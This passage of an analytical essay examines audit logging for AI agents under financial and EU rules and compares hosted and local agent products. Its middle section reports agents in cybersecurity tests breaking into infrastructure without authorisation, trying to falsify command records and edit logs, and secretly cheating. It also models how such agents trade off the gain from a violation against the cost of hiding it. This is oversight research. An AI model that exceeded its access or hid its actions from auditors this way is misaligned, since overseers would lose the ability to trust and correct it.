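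Some law firms use firmer language than FINRA. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists prompt and output logs among the parameters of monitoring, without FINRA's "may". Baker Donelson tells clients that if an agent can act without human approval, they "must be able to explain" what it decided and why. This advice is sensible, and some of it has a legal basis. FINRA Rule 3110 already requires a reasonably designed system of supervision, and a brokerage that could not find out what its agent had done would struggle to show that it had one. But FINRA has not turned that general duty into a specific requirement to log every run.

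Banks have even less guidance. In April 2026 the main US banking regulators issued revised guidance on managing the risks of models (SR 26-2). *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out that the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to rely on their general risk management.

A law that isn't about record-keeping can still make records necessary. When a US lender refuses credit, Regulation B requires it to give the applicant specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. Guda and colleagues had to meet this requirement when they used a group of agents to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. One agent fetched documents, another interpreted them, and a third assembled the result. To explain an outcome, the lender needed to know which document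 each factor came from.

The system logged its tool calls, but an internal audit found that nobody could match them to the decisions they had affected. The team also discovered that the agents had been applying an outdated policy and demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. None of the agent software the team used produced adequate evidence for each decision by itself, so they had to build that part and record the messages between agents. This is one deployment, described by people who worked on it, but it is a useful example of a firm that had plenty of logs and still couldn't provide the information the law required.

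### Is a prompt a record?

The SEC's much older Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep business communications, including internal memoranda, for three years. FINRA acknowledges that generative AI can raise record-keeping issues, but its chapter on the subject does not specify which prompts and outputs brokers must keep. An email to a brokerage's client is a business communication whether a person or an agent wrote it. If an agent wrote it, it is less clear whether the brokerage must also keep the adviser's instruction and everything the agent produced before the email.

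The argument for keeping the instruction is that the firm would have had to keep the adviser's message if she had emailed a human assistant and asked him to deal with the client's complaint. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so it would be odd if the duty disappeared when the same message went to software. If it did, a firm could reduce its records by giving instructions to agents instead of employees. The instruction may also be the best evidence of what the adviser authorised.

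On the other side, a communication ordinarily has a person at each end. Brokers do not normally treat a search query or a spreadsheet formula as correspondence, and a prompt may be closer to those. An agent also generates a lot of text that nobody reads, including discarded drafts. If all of that counted, one client's question could create hundreds of records. FINRA's phrase "may include storing" gives this view only weak support. The wording would be strange for something already compulsory, but FINRA was discussing how firms supervise AI, not what Rule 17a-4 covers.

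Which records a brokerage must keep depends largely on whether an agent is more like a colleague or a tool, and it has features of both. The case for keeping the adviser's instruction and her approval of the refund seems stronger than the case for keeping every intermediate output. But when the agent opened the brother's file, it sent a request to a database, which is difficult to describe as a communication. A brokerage could therefore keep the instruction, the approval and the email, and still have no record of how his balance got into the email.

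### Voluntary guidance on shared records and identity

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreement among experts with no legal force, makes auditability one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The wider report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and leading AI developers contributed to its part on agents.

The Consensus's most relevant advice concerns work that passes between several agents. Suppose the brokerage's agent asks an accounting firm's agent to calculate the tax on a sale. Each firm logs only its own part of the job. The Consensus assigns the task of combining these logs to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to the agents and passes results between them. That may be a cloud company. If the brokerage runs the layer on its own server, it must combine the logs itself and will depend on the accounting firm for part of the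 evidence.

Linking records into a single trail also requires reliable names for the agents. Guda and colleagues found that their identity system was built on the assumption that every user was an employee with a job description. Their agents ended up with general-purpose accounts that had far more access than any one task required. An entry made under such an account may not show which agent acted, or for whom.

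In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre asked for comments on how to identify agents, connect their actions to a person's authority, and log those actions in a form that others can verify. The paper proposes a project and does not require anyone to keep a log.

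### Does any rule say where an agent must run?

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule or guidance | Who must keep or do what | For how long | In force? | Must the agent run in a particular place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers build high-risk systems that can log events automatically | The system's lifetime | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in regulated products | No |
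| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers keep the logs under their control | At least six months | Same dates | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers keep the logs under their control | At least six months | Same dates | No |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers keep business communications; the status of prompts is unsettled | Three years for communications | Yes | No |
| Regulation B, credit refusals | Lenders give accurate reasons, so they need evidence of the factors used | The duty to give reasons sets no period for agent logs | Yes | No |
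| FINRA's 2026 report and post | Brokers may store prompt and output logs | No period given | Guidance; no new duty | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Whoever runs the orchestration layer joins up the trail | No legal period | Voluntary | No |
| NIST concept paper | Nobody yet; it asks how agents should log | None | Not a rule | No |

None of these rules requires hosted execution. Most assign duties to a role, such as provider, deployer or broker, and anyone in those roles can run an agent on their own machines. The advice in the Singapore Consensus comes closest to favouring a platform, because a cloud company often runs the orchestration layer. But if a customer ran that layer instead, the customer would have the duty.

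A rule can still make one arrangement more convenient than another without requiring it. A provider that can see every run can more easily meet the EU's duty to monitor a product after sale. A log that exists only on an adviser's laptop is risky for a brokerage that must keep it for six months or three years. The brokerage could copy each log to a server that the adviser cannot edit, but it would have to build and maintain that system itself. A hosted service usually stores the log from the start.

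## Why is a full record easier to make on a hosted platform?

The rules let firms choose where an agent runs, so the case for hosting is practical. The argument is that a hosted platform can observe the whole run, access reasoning that its customers cannot, keep the log where the agent cannot change it, and spread the cost of logging over many customers. Some of these claims are stronger than others, and some apply equally to any firm that runs its own agents carefully.

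### Who sees which part of a run

Whoever runs an agent sees its inputs and outputs by default, as Chan and colleagues point out, and can store them without asking anyone for access. When the agent is hosted, the platform company runs it, not the brokerage.

Other companies see less of an agent's run than the hosted platform does. A tool's operator sees only that tool's part of the run, and a cloud company that just rents out a machine can normally tell only how busy the machine is and how much data moves in and out. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could use these signs to spot very large deployments and ask what records their operators keep, but this would not show an investigator what happened in a single run.

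The grid below applies this to the brokerage's run. It lists what each party could record during its normal work, whether or not it keeps any records.

| Event | Operator of the loop | Company serving the model | Cloud company renting out the machine | Operator of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adviser forwards the message | Message | Message | Machine activity | Nothing |
| 2. Agent reads client's file | Request and contents | Request and contents | Machine activity | A lookup |
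| 3. Agent reads brother's file | Request and contents | Request and contents | Machine activity | A lookup |
| 4. Permission check blocks the sale | Request and refusal | Request and error message | Machine activity | Nothing |
| 5. Agent refunds the fee | Request, approval and result | Request and result | Machine activity | A $60 payment |
| 6. Agent emails the client | Text and result | Text and result | Machine activity | The email |

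The company serving the model sees almost as much as the operator of the loop, because the loop sends it each tool result with the next query. That company doesn't see the adviser approve the refund, because the adviser clicks a button in the loop and the loop sends the model only the result.

Which firm is in which position depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Sees every event | Sees all but the approval | Sees machine activity only |
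|---|---|---|---|
| All at the model company | Model company | Nobody else | The model company's cloud supplier, if it has one |
| Customer's cloud account | Brokerage | Whoever serves the model | Cloud company |
| Laptop with a remote model | Adviser, on the laptop | Model company | Nobody |
| Customer's own hardware | Brokerage | Nobody | Nobody |

A hosted platform therefore gets a complete view with no effort from the customer, but the brokerage has the same view whenever it runs the loop itself. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide on a security blog, tells firms to build the record into the loop for this reason. The laptop is the difficult case because the firm has no record until it collects the log.

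A company that sees a run may also not keep the record for long. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default is to keep data sent through its API for 30 days, or not at all for customers with zero data retention. A brokerage must keep business communications for three years, so it could not rely on OpenAI's copy.

### Reasoning that customers cannot log

Current models usually write working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. At the brokerage, this text might show that the agent mistook the brother's balance for part of the family trust, or that it correctly identified the account as his and included the balance anyway.

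OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well a second model could predict properties of a first model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated, when given different parts of a run. Across 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, the second model did substantially better in almost every setting with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final outputs. However, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, warns that a model may act on a different strategy from the one its chain of thought suggests.

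Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose documentation is clearest on this point, do not let customers log the full text of a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, though customers can request a summary written by a different model. By default, the newest Claude models return their reasoning only as an encrypted copy, which the customer sends back with the next query. A request for the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer may be refused. OpenAI's documentation, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a similar arrangement. Codex, for example, receives encrypted blocks.

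Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models switched to summaries, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to Anthropic's guide, the summaries are meant to prevent misuse. An Anthropic support page cites distillation (training another model on Claude's output) as a reason for tighter rules on reusing the encrypted blocks. It adds that encryption protects private information if a transcript leaks. The newest models can read a block only for the account that created it or a linked account, so an investigator who copied the brokerage's log could not submit the block from an unrelated account.

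Running the agent loop on a laptop doesn't guarantee a readable record of the model's reasoning. Technology blogger McCanna opened the session logs that Claude Code had saved to disk and found a 600-character encrypted signature where the reasoning should have been. McCanna concluded from the documentation that full output required an enterprise agreement, so a large bank might be able to negotiate for more of it than a small brokerage gets.

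Summaries can also go missing, so a firm that has switched them on could still have gaps in its log. A reply in the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* acknowledged that OpenAI's older o3 models sometimes left out the summary, particularly when a request included tools, as an agent's requests normally do. Another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, describes a fault that made one type of summary come back empty on several GPT-5 models.

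A model company that withholds its model's reasoning is in a strong position to keep records of it. But this gives the brokerage little reason to move its agent to the company's hosted service, because the service's log may also omit the reasoning, as Anthropic's does. The brokerage would gain only if the company agreed to open its own records in an investigation.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that investigators from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought. A small brokerage with a complaint about one email would probably not get the same access.

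A firm that wants to hold its own record of a model's reasoning can use a downloadable model. A user in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for others to run, gives full access to its reasoning text. The most complete record of reasoning may therefore come from the customer's own hardware.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands on the adviser's laptop may be able to edit any file the adviser can edit, including its own log. A hosted platform can avoid this by keeping the log on a different machine from the tools.

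The Hugging Face incident shows that agents may try to falsify records of their actions. The agents' task was to exploit particular software weaknesses and submit the answer strings they found. Many had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on how they had done so and looked for ways to defeat it. Some worked out how to make a record of computer commands appear to show different actions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that some agents tried to modify the local logs, although these were not the authoritative record.

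*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses this incident to motivate an economic model. The agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and if it breaks the rules, it also chooses how much effort to spend on hiding the evidence. The company overseeing it commits to auditing with some probability and sets the penalty through the agent's training objective. The agent knows this probability and picks whatever scores best. Agents differ in how much they gain from a violation.

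In a simplified version, an agent's score for breaking the rules, compared with obeying them, is:

*gain − cost of hiding − (chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the evidence × penalty)*

The agent obeys if its expected payoff from a violation is below zero however it tries to hide the violation. In an invented example, an audit finds an unhidden violation 90% of the time, and the penalty is 50 points. The agent can rewrite its command history, which lowers its payoff by 2 points and reduces the chance of detection to 30%. One type of agent gains 3 points from a violation, and another gains 10.

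| Share of runs audited | Agent that gains 3 | Agent that gains 10 | Chance of catching the agent that gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 4.5% |
| 10% | Obeys | Violates and hides it | 3% |
| 54% | Obeys | Obeys | – |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% stops the agent with less to gain from breaking the rules. The other agent keeps breaking them but starts to hide it, so the company catches it less often. The paper's central result is that more audits can deter some violations and make the remaining ones harder to find. A company that saw its catch rate fall might wrongly conclude that its agents were behaving better.

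A bigger penalty can replace frequent audits, within limits. With a penalty of 500 points in the same example, auditing 6% of runs would deter both agents. But if erasing all the evidence takes only 4 points from an agent's gain, the agent that gains 10 still keeps 6, and no penalty or audit rate can deter it. The company then has to make erasure harder or impossible, or make the violation less attractive, for example by giving credit to an agent that stops and reports that it can't do the task.

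Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not be able to learn in advance which runs the company will audit, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. If an agent can pay to learn the audit schedule, deterrence requires a minimum audit rate that larger penalties cannot reduce.

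Moving the log therefore helps with only one condition, and that condition held in the Hugging Face incident, where the evidence of the main violation survived the known attempts to alter it. According to Gans and Holden, the failures were in the penalty and the timing of the check. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and most of the tasks the agents discussed were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. Since the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, they lost nothing by trying to cheat. The grader was also fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to study it.

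*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a separate model. In its main example, 30% of tasks are impossible. Once the company penalizes cheating, the agent works honestly on the tasks it can solve and cheats secretly on the others. It reports impossible tasks truthfully if the reward for doing so is high enough. The result held when a standard learning algorithm trained the agent, but the test used only one algorithm, and the agent knew which tasks were impossible.

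Real agents may not calculate like this. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* tested models on programming tasks in which they could cheat, and recorded every action outside the agents' container. A threat of review deterred one of the main models tested, but one sentence stating the rule stopped all of them from cheating. That is encouraging for simple cases, but it does not settle what happens after long training that rewards cheating, which is what the two theoretical models describe.

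Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, advises companies to check whether reviewers can reconstruct important actions without relying on the software under review. Nordqvist also notes that Gans and Holden did not test any controls in a working company network.

Separating the log from the agent doesn't require a hosted platform. The loop could send each event, as it happens, to a server in the brokerage's own office. The agent would have no password for that server, so it couldn't change the log. The server would also protect the log from the adviser, who may have her own reasons to edit it. So although separation is a strong reason not to keep the only copy on the laptop, it is a weak reason to give the log to the model company.

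### Uniform logs and the cost of building them

A hosted platform records the same kinds of event in the same format for every run. Twenty advisers running agents on their laptops may have different software versions and settings. One laptop might log the text of messages, which OpenTelemetry's conventions make optional, while another logs only that an exchange took place. An investigator could compare the first laptop's runs with the platform's but would learn little from the second laptop's log. A firm can require the same settings on every laptop, but someone has to apply them and check that they stay in place.

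Collecting and protecting logs is mostly a fixed cost, because the system needs much the same design whether it handles a hundred runs or a million. Chan and colleagues note that more detailed logging costs more, that the logs take more expertise to analyse, and that cloud companies may have cost advantages because of their scale.

Suppose a small brokerage makes 12,000 agent runs a year and a large one makes 3 million. Suppose also that either firm would pay $150,000 a year plus one cent per run to build and maintain its own logging system, or $5,000 a year for set-up and supervision plus ten cents per run for hosting and log storage on a hosted platform.

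| | Small brokerage | Large brokerage |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a year | 12,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Own system, total | $150,120 | $180,000 |
| Own system, per run | $12.51 | $0.06 |
| Hosted platform, total | $6,200 | $305,000 |
| Hosted platform, per run | $0.52 | $0.10 |

The small brokerage would pay about 24 times as much for its own system as for the hosted one, but the large brokerage would save $125,000 a year by building its own. With these prices, the two options cost the same at about 1.6 million runs a year.

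The answer depends heavily on the fixed cost. If good free software cut it from $150,000 to $20,000, the two options would cost the same at about 167,000 runs. The small brokerage would still choose the hosted platform, but many medium-sized firms would not. A specialist could also spread the fixed cost by storing logs for hundreds of firms that run their own agents. A large firm probably has some of the equipment already, because it has to keep emails and trading records.

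Of the four claims, this one gives a small firm the clearest reason to prefer hosting. The firm could in principle make an equally good record itself, but it may have nobody to build the system and little reason to hire someone for 12,000 runs.

A firm may have to pay to analyse its logs as well as store them. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence from the Hugging Face incident. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the agents had also left about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up. The investigators needed OpenAI to raise their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An inquiry into six events at a brokerage would cost far less, but METR's spending suggests that investigating a single serious incident could cost more than years of logging. The firm would face that cost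 wherever its agents ran.

### What a hosted platform misses

A hosted platform can record the whole loop, but not what happens inside the brokerage's own systems. Suppose the brokerage's software collects the adviser's approval and passes it to the platform. The platform's record would show that someone with the brokerage's credentials had approved the refund, but might not show who. It would show that the brother's file arrived, but not why the client database released it. If the adviser then telephoned the client to apologise, only the brokerage would have a record of the call.

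The loop's record can also miss much of what a tool does. An agent might run a short program on the brokerage's server that opens 10,000 client files and returns one average. The loop would record only the program and the average, so an investigator would need the server's own records to find out which files the program opened. When the tools run on the customer's machines, the customer is in the best position to make those records. A platform that supplied the machines could make them too, but only for activity inside its own network.

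The gaps get wider when several organisations' agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that planning and discussion are spread over many agents and handovers, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. A shared platform would solve this only if every participant used it, and Chan and colleagues warn that this degree of dependence could concentrate power in a few firms.

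An article in Fortune (2026) proposes dividing the record among the companies involved instead. When an agent buys something, the retailer would record the agent, the rule it applied, the time, the decision and the outcome. The payment service would keep its own part, and the agent's provider would keep the user's instruction and the approved rule. All three would make their records tamper-evident and use the same task reference, so an investigator could join the parts without any company having held all of them. The plan depends on every company taking part, and the reference has to be short-lived because even a random identifier can link a person's activity across services.

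Confidential data is a more immediate obstacle. A log detailed enough to explain the brokerage's email contains both clients' files, and some business customers refuse to let a model company keep such material. In 2024, Chan and colleagues described services that promised not to log prompts or answers, though Google's version kept them for 72 hours. They note that some cloud companies made such promises but still checked automatically for abuse as the model ran. A firm with this arrangement could have every run checked and still have no record of the runs a week later.

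The customer must then choose between confidentiality and the platform's ready-made log. For example, a brokerage that has promised its clients zero data retention cannot use Claude Managed Agents for their files. It would have to run the agent loop itself and pay for its own record, or keep the agent away from those files.

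## Have logging demands moved agents onto hosted platforms?

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is a good test case because both its record-keeping and where it runs changed during 2026. In March, an organisation could not get a transcript of what Cowork had done for its staff. By the end of August, large customers could, and Anthropic kept the transcripts for six years by default. Anthropic also moved many Cowork tasks from users' computers to its own cloud. But it was individual subscribers who lost the choice of where tasks ran, and organisations could get the new transcripts while still running the agent locally.

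### How Cowork got a central record

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Macs. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it ran on the user's own computer inside an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. It could work directly on local files, so an employee could give it a folder of contracts and ask for a table of renewal dates.

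An employer could find out little about such a run afterwards. According to a late-March copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which customers use to fetch records of how their staff use Claude. Cowork kept its conversation history on each user's computer, and administrators could not manage or export it centrally. Anthropic advised organisations that needed audit trails for compliance not to enable Cowork for regulated work. It offered telemetry on usage, costs and tool activity, but warned that this did not replace an audit log.

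MintMCP's blog post *Claude Cowork Audit Logging Gap* (2026) called the omission an "architectural limitation" and suggested that regulated teams either use Claude's chat product instead or connect to the model through an API and build their own audit layer. A firm that took the first suggestion would have chosen a hosted product over a local agent partly because the local agent lacked a log. The post doesn't say how many firms did so, and MintMCP, which sells logging software, had an interest in making the problem sound serious.

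Anthropic expanded Cowork's telemetry when the product left preview on 9 April. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says the expanded telemetry covered tool calls, the files Cowork read or changed, and whether each action was approved manually or automatically. The customer runs the server that collects this data, so the customer holds the record.

In August, Anthropic added transcripts to its Compliance API for customers on Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give the dates. On 3 August the API began to return transcripts of Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone, which run in Anthropic's cloud. On 11 August it added Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' own machines. Both features left beta on 26 August. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* described the result as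 a "server-hosted transcript" that "closes a gap".

Anthropic closed the gap without moving the agent, so the limitation was less architectural than MintMCP had thought. Even a local Cowork session sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the company records these requests as they arrive and reconstructs the conversation from them. Anthropic installs nothing on the laptop and collects only what the agent was already sending.

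Agents could stay where they were while their records moved to Anthropic. In March, an investigator would have had to find the right laptop to read a transcript. Since August, an Enterprise customer has been able to get it from Anthropic, which keeps it for six years unless the customer sets a different period. Other vendors may also hold copies. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of products that use the API, including archives from Global Relay and Hadrius designed for SEC and FINRA record-keeping.

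### What the new record covers

If the brokerage's adviser had used Cowork on her laptop, the transcript would include her instruction, the request to open the brother's file, the text that came back, and the email. By default, the API cuts off each tool input and each piece of a tool result after 10,000 bytes, which is a few pages of text. If the brother's balance came near the end of a long file, the reviewer would have to request the longer version to see it. The transcript leaves out the model's thinking, the agent's standing instructions, and any images.

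The transcript also contains only prompts, replies, tool calls and results, so it might not show the adviser's click to approve the refund. The brokerage would need telemetry for that. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says that the telemetry shows whether the user approved or rejected each action, or whether Cowork went ahead under existing permissions. An identifier links these events to the prompt that started them. However, current versions of the desktop app leave the text of prompts, replies and tool inputs out of the telemetry unless an administrator turns it on, so with the default settings the brokerage would still need the transcript to show what the email said.

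Anthropic records local sessions only while the customer has the Compliance API switched on. In a course for administrators, it warns that sessions missed while the API is off cannot be recovered later. A brokerage that switched it on only after receiving a complaint would have no transcript of the session that led to the complaint.

Running an agent in the cloud did not guarantee a transcript. The August beta excluded Claude Code on the web and sessions that ran on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms, and Anthropic still lists these exclusions. The Compliance API returns a transcript for a programmer who uses Claude Code on a laptop with an Enterprise login, but not for a colleague who uses it in the cloud.

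The Claude Platform, where companies build their own agents, had a similar gap. The Compliance API, which Anthropic brought to that platform in March, covered events such as creating a password-like key or downloading a file. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) says that the API did not log exchanges with the model, and Anthropic confirms that it still does not provide their content there. Customers of Claude Managed Agents can fetch the history of a run from that service instead.

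A cloud transcript can also be easier to lose than a local one. Employees can delete their chats, and deleting a chat also deletes any cloud session Claude started from it. Transcripts of local sessions stay available until the retention period ends, no matter what the employee deletes on the laptop. An adviser could therefore hide a mistake more easily in a hosted session than in a local one, unless her firm had already archived the transcript.

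### Which users moved to the cloud

Cowork became available on the web and on phones in July, with sessions running on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, gives practical reasons for the change: work continues after the user closes the laptop, scheduled tasks run with no device switched on, and people who can't install a desktop app can use Cowork in a browser. It doesn't mention audit records. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that sessions would run in the cloud by default but could still run locally.

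On 6 October, Anthropic removed the option to run new Cowork tasks locally on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans for individuals. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says these subscribers cannot switch back, and directs anyone who wants to work locally to Claude Code.

If demand for audit records had caused the move, the customers who most need them should have moved first, but the current settings show nearly the opposite. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* with the availability of the Compliance API. HIPAA is the US law that protects health information.

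| Plan | Where new Cowork tasks can run | Transcripts through the Compliance API |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Ultra | Cloud only | No |
| Team | Cloud on by default; the organisation can turn it off | No |
| Enterprise | Cloud off by default; the organisation can turn it on | Yes, for six years by default |
| Enterprise with the HIPAA settings for local Cowork | User's computer only | Yes, for up to 30 days |

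Individual subscribers have to use the cloud for new tasks, even though they have no compliance department checking their work. A hospital that applies the HIPAA settings to Cowork has to keep the agent on its staff's computers. Regulation in this case favours local execution, although Anthropic still stores a copy of the transcript for up to 30 days.

Enterprise customers may follow the individual subscribers later. On 23 October, Anthropic made a combined version of chat and Cowork generally available to them. It runs agentic work in Anthropic's cloud, but organisations that don't turn it on can keep the separate products. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) presents the change as a way to make Claude simpler to use, and the customers it quotes like having one product and being able to switch devices.

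The Compliance API began returning chats from the combined version on 8 October, about two weeks before that launch. Logging may therefore have been a condition of hosting but not the reason for it. A bank might refuse a cloud agent that keeps no records, yet have little interest in one just because its records are good. The order of two releases is weak evidence for this explanation, and companies don't always announce all their reasons. But it fits the facts better than the idea that Anthropic moved Cowork to the cloud to log it.

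### Local agents with central logs

OpenAI centrally collects records from agents on its employees' computers. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff use Codex in a desktop app, a command line or a code editor. Administrators set rules that users cannot override. Everyone must log in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which makes their Codex activity available on OpenAI's compliance log platform.

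Codex can also export telemetry on users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections, which OpenAI uses to investigate security alerts. If monitoring software reports that Codex did something unusual on a laptop, a separate AI agent compares the alert with the user's original request and the steps that followed, then gives its analysis to the security team. The team decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem. The Codex logs can show that an engineer asked for a file to be changed, while ordinary security software might show only that it had changed.

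This set-up deals with much of the problem of inconsistent settings on different laptops. But OpenAI's experience may not carry over fully to other firms, because OpenAI makes the model, so its staff's prompts go to their own employer. A brokerage that copied the arrangement would be sending its clients' information to an outside firm.

### What hosted services record by default

AgentCore is Amazon AWS's hosted service for agents. Customers can bring an agent they have written or use a loop that Amazon supplies. For customers' own agents, AWS provides basic measurements by default, but a detailed trace of each step requires extra code. Customers must also complete a one-time set-up before they can view traces.

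Amazon's own loop records much more. According to AWS's *Observability and cost controls*, it logs every model call, tool call and command from the first run, with the timing and content of each step, and the customer doesn't have to configure anything. The difference seems to come from who wrote the loop, since both kinds of agent can run on Amazon's servers.

Even on a hosted platform, an agent's records can end up in several places. In *I tried out the new feature where Amazon Bedrock AgentCore trace spans*, Jinno (2026) explains that traces used to go to a log shared across the customer's account, while each agent's other logs went to a separate one. Since July 2026, AWS has been able to put an agent's traces, prompts and logs together.

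AWS stores these records in CloudWatch, its monitoring service. According to AWS, the CloudWatch dashboard can also list agents that run outside AgentCore, so a firm can use Amazon's logging tools without moving its agents to AgentCore.

The coding tool Cursor keeps narrower audit logs. They record events such as logins and changed settings, but Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* says they never contain prompts, agents' output or generated code. Customers who want a record of the work itself have to use hooks, small programs that run at set points as an agent works.

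| Product | Where the loop and tools run | What the customer can retrieve | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork or Claude Code on a computer, Enterprise plan | User's computer | Transcripts, while the Compliance API is on | Anthropic |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Cloud servers | No transcript through the Compliance API | – |
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic's servers | Every model call, tool call and result | Anthropic |
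| Codex, as OpenAI's staff use it | Employee's computer | Prompts, approvals and tool results, after configuration | OpenAI |
| AgentCore with Amazon's loop | Amazon's servers | Every step, including its content | CloudWatch |
| AgentCore with the customer's own loop | Amazon's servers | Basic measurements; traces need extra code | CloudWatch |

A buyer therefore learns little about an agent's record from the fact that it is hosted. The brokerage would have to ask which events the service logs, whether the logs include the content of those events, and which settings someone has to turn on first.

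### Compliance as a reason to stay local

Companies have also asked for ways to keep agents inside their own networks. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI added local execution to its agent-building toolkit in response to this demand. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced an option to run tools on the customer's machines. It advertises that sensitive files stay within the customer's network, under the customer's own security controls and audit logging.

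A firm that already logs activity on its computers and databases could have a reason to run an agent locally. If the agent runs in a model company's cloud, the firm has to import a separate log and match it with its own.

Anthropic's Cowork lets administrators run the company's usual security sensor inside the virtual machine for local sessions, a feature still in beta, but not for cloud sessions. A company can also choose to collect the full text of prompts and replies from sessions started in the desktop app. For sessions started on the web or a phone, it gets only metadata, such as which tool the agent used and whether the call succeeded, and has to use Anthropic's copy to read what was said. A firm that wants a detailed log in its own custody therefore has a reason to keep its staff on the desktop app.

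Claude Desktop also has a third-party mode, separate from the standard one in which users sign in to an Anthropic account. According to Anthropic's *Data storage*, this mode stores chats and Cowork tasks on the device. The standard app uploads them only if the organisation has turned on a migration to Claude Enterprise. A firm could use this mode to keep the history off Anthropic's servers, but someone would have to collect it from each device.

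These features show that vendors expect some customers to want local execution, but not how many customers use it. A firm might also want it for reasons unrelated to records, such as letting an agent use an internal database without exposing a password.

### Other reasons to host an agent

Long tasks are one reason to choose a hosted service. Anthropic recommends Claude Managed Agents for work that takes minutes or hours and involves many tool calls. A laptop is poorly suited to a six-hour task because its owner may close it before the task finishes. In the same guidance, Anthropic suggests a hosted environment for customers who want secure machines with the necessary software already installed.

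Security is a less decisive reason for moving agents onto hosted platforms. A cloud session of Anthropic's Cowork cannot reach private addresses on the company's network, and it can open local files only through the desktop app, in folders the user has connected. These restrictions could limit the damage if a malicious document misled the agent. But local Cowork sessions run code in a virtual machine, so a firm can get some isolation without hosting.

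Companies can use a powerful model without hosted execution, but their choice of model can affect who holds the data. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and offers zero data retention only with special authorisation. A brokerage that wants this model may have to let Anthropic keep its prompts for a month, even if it runs the whole agent loop itself.

Hosting can save a small firm the cost of building its own logging system, as the example of the two brokerages showed. But a company might also choose a hosted agent because it comes with a subscription it already pays for, without considering the cost of logging.

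Anthropic's figures on how people use Cowork are consistent with people choosing hosted agents for convenience. Anthropic reported in July that software development made up less than 10% of Cowork's use, and that business operations and content creation made up about half. People who prepare reports between meetings may well value an agent they can check from a phone. But the figures don't cover where Cowork ran or why people chose to run it there.

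### How to measure the effect of logging

The August releases created a brief natural experiment. From 3 to 11 August, the Compliance API returned transcripts of Cowork sessions in the cloud but not of those on users' computers. If access to records determined where firms ran agents, firms that needed transcripts should have used the cloud more during that period. But eight days is probably too short for a bank to change its policy. Anthropic had also doubled Cowork's usage limits until 5 August, partly to promote the web and mobile launch, so a change in use might have had nothing to do with transcripts.

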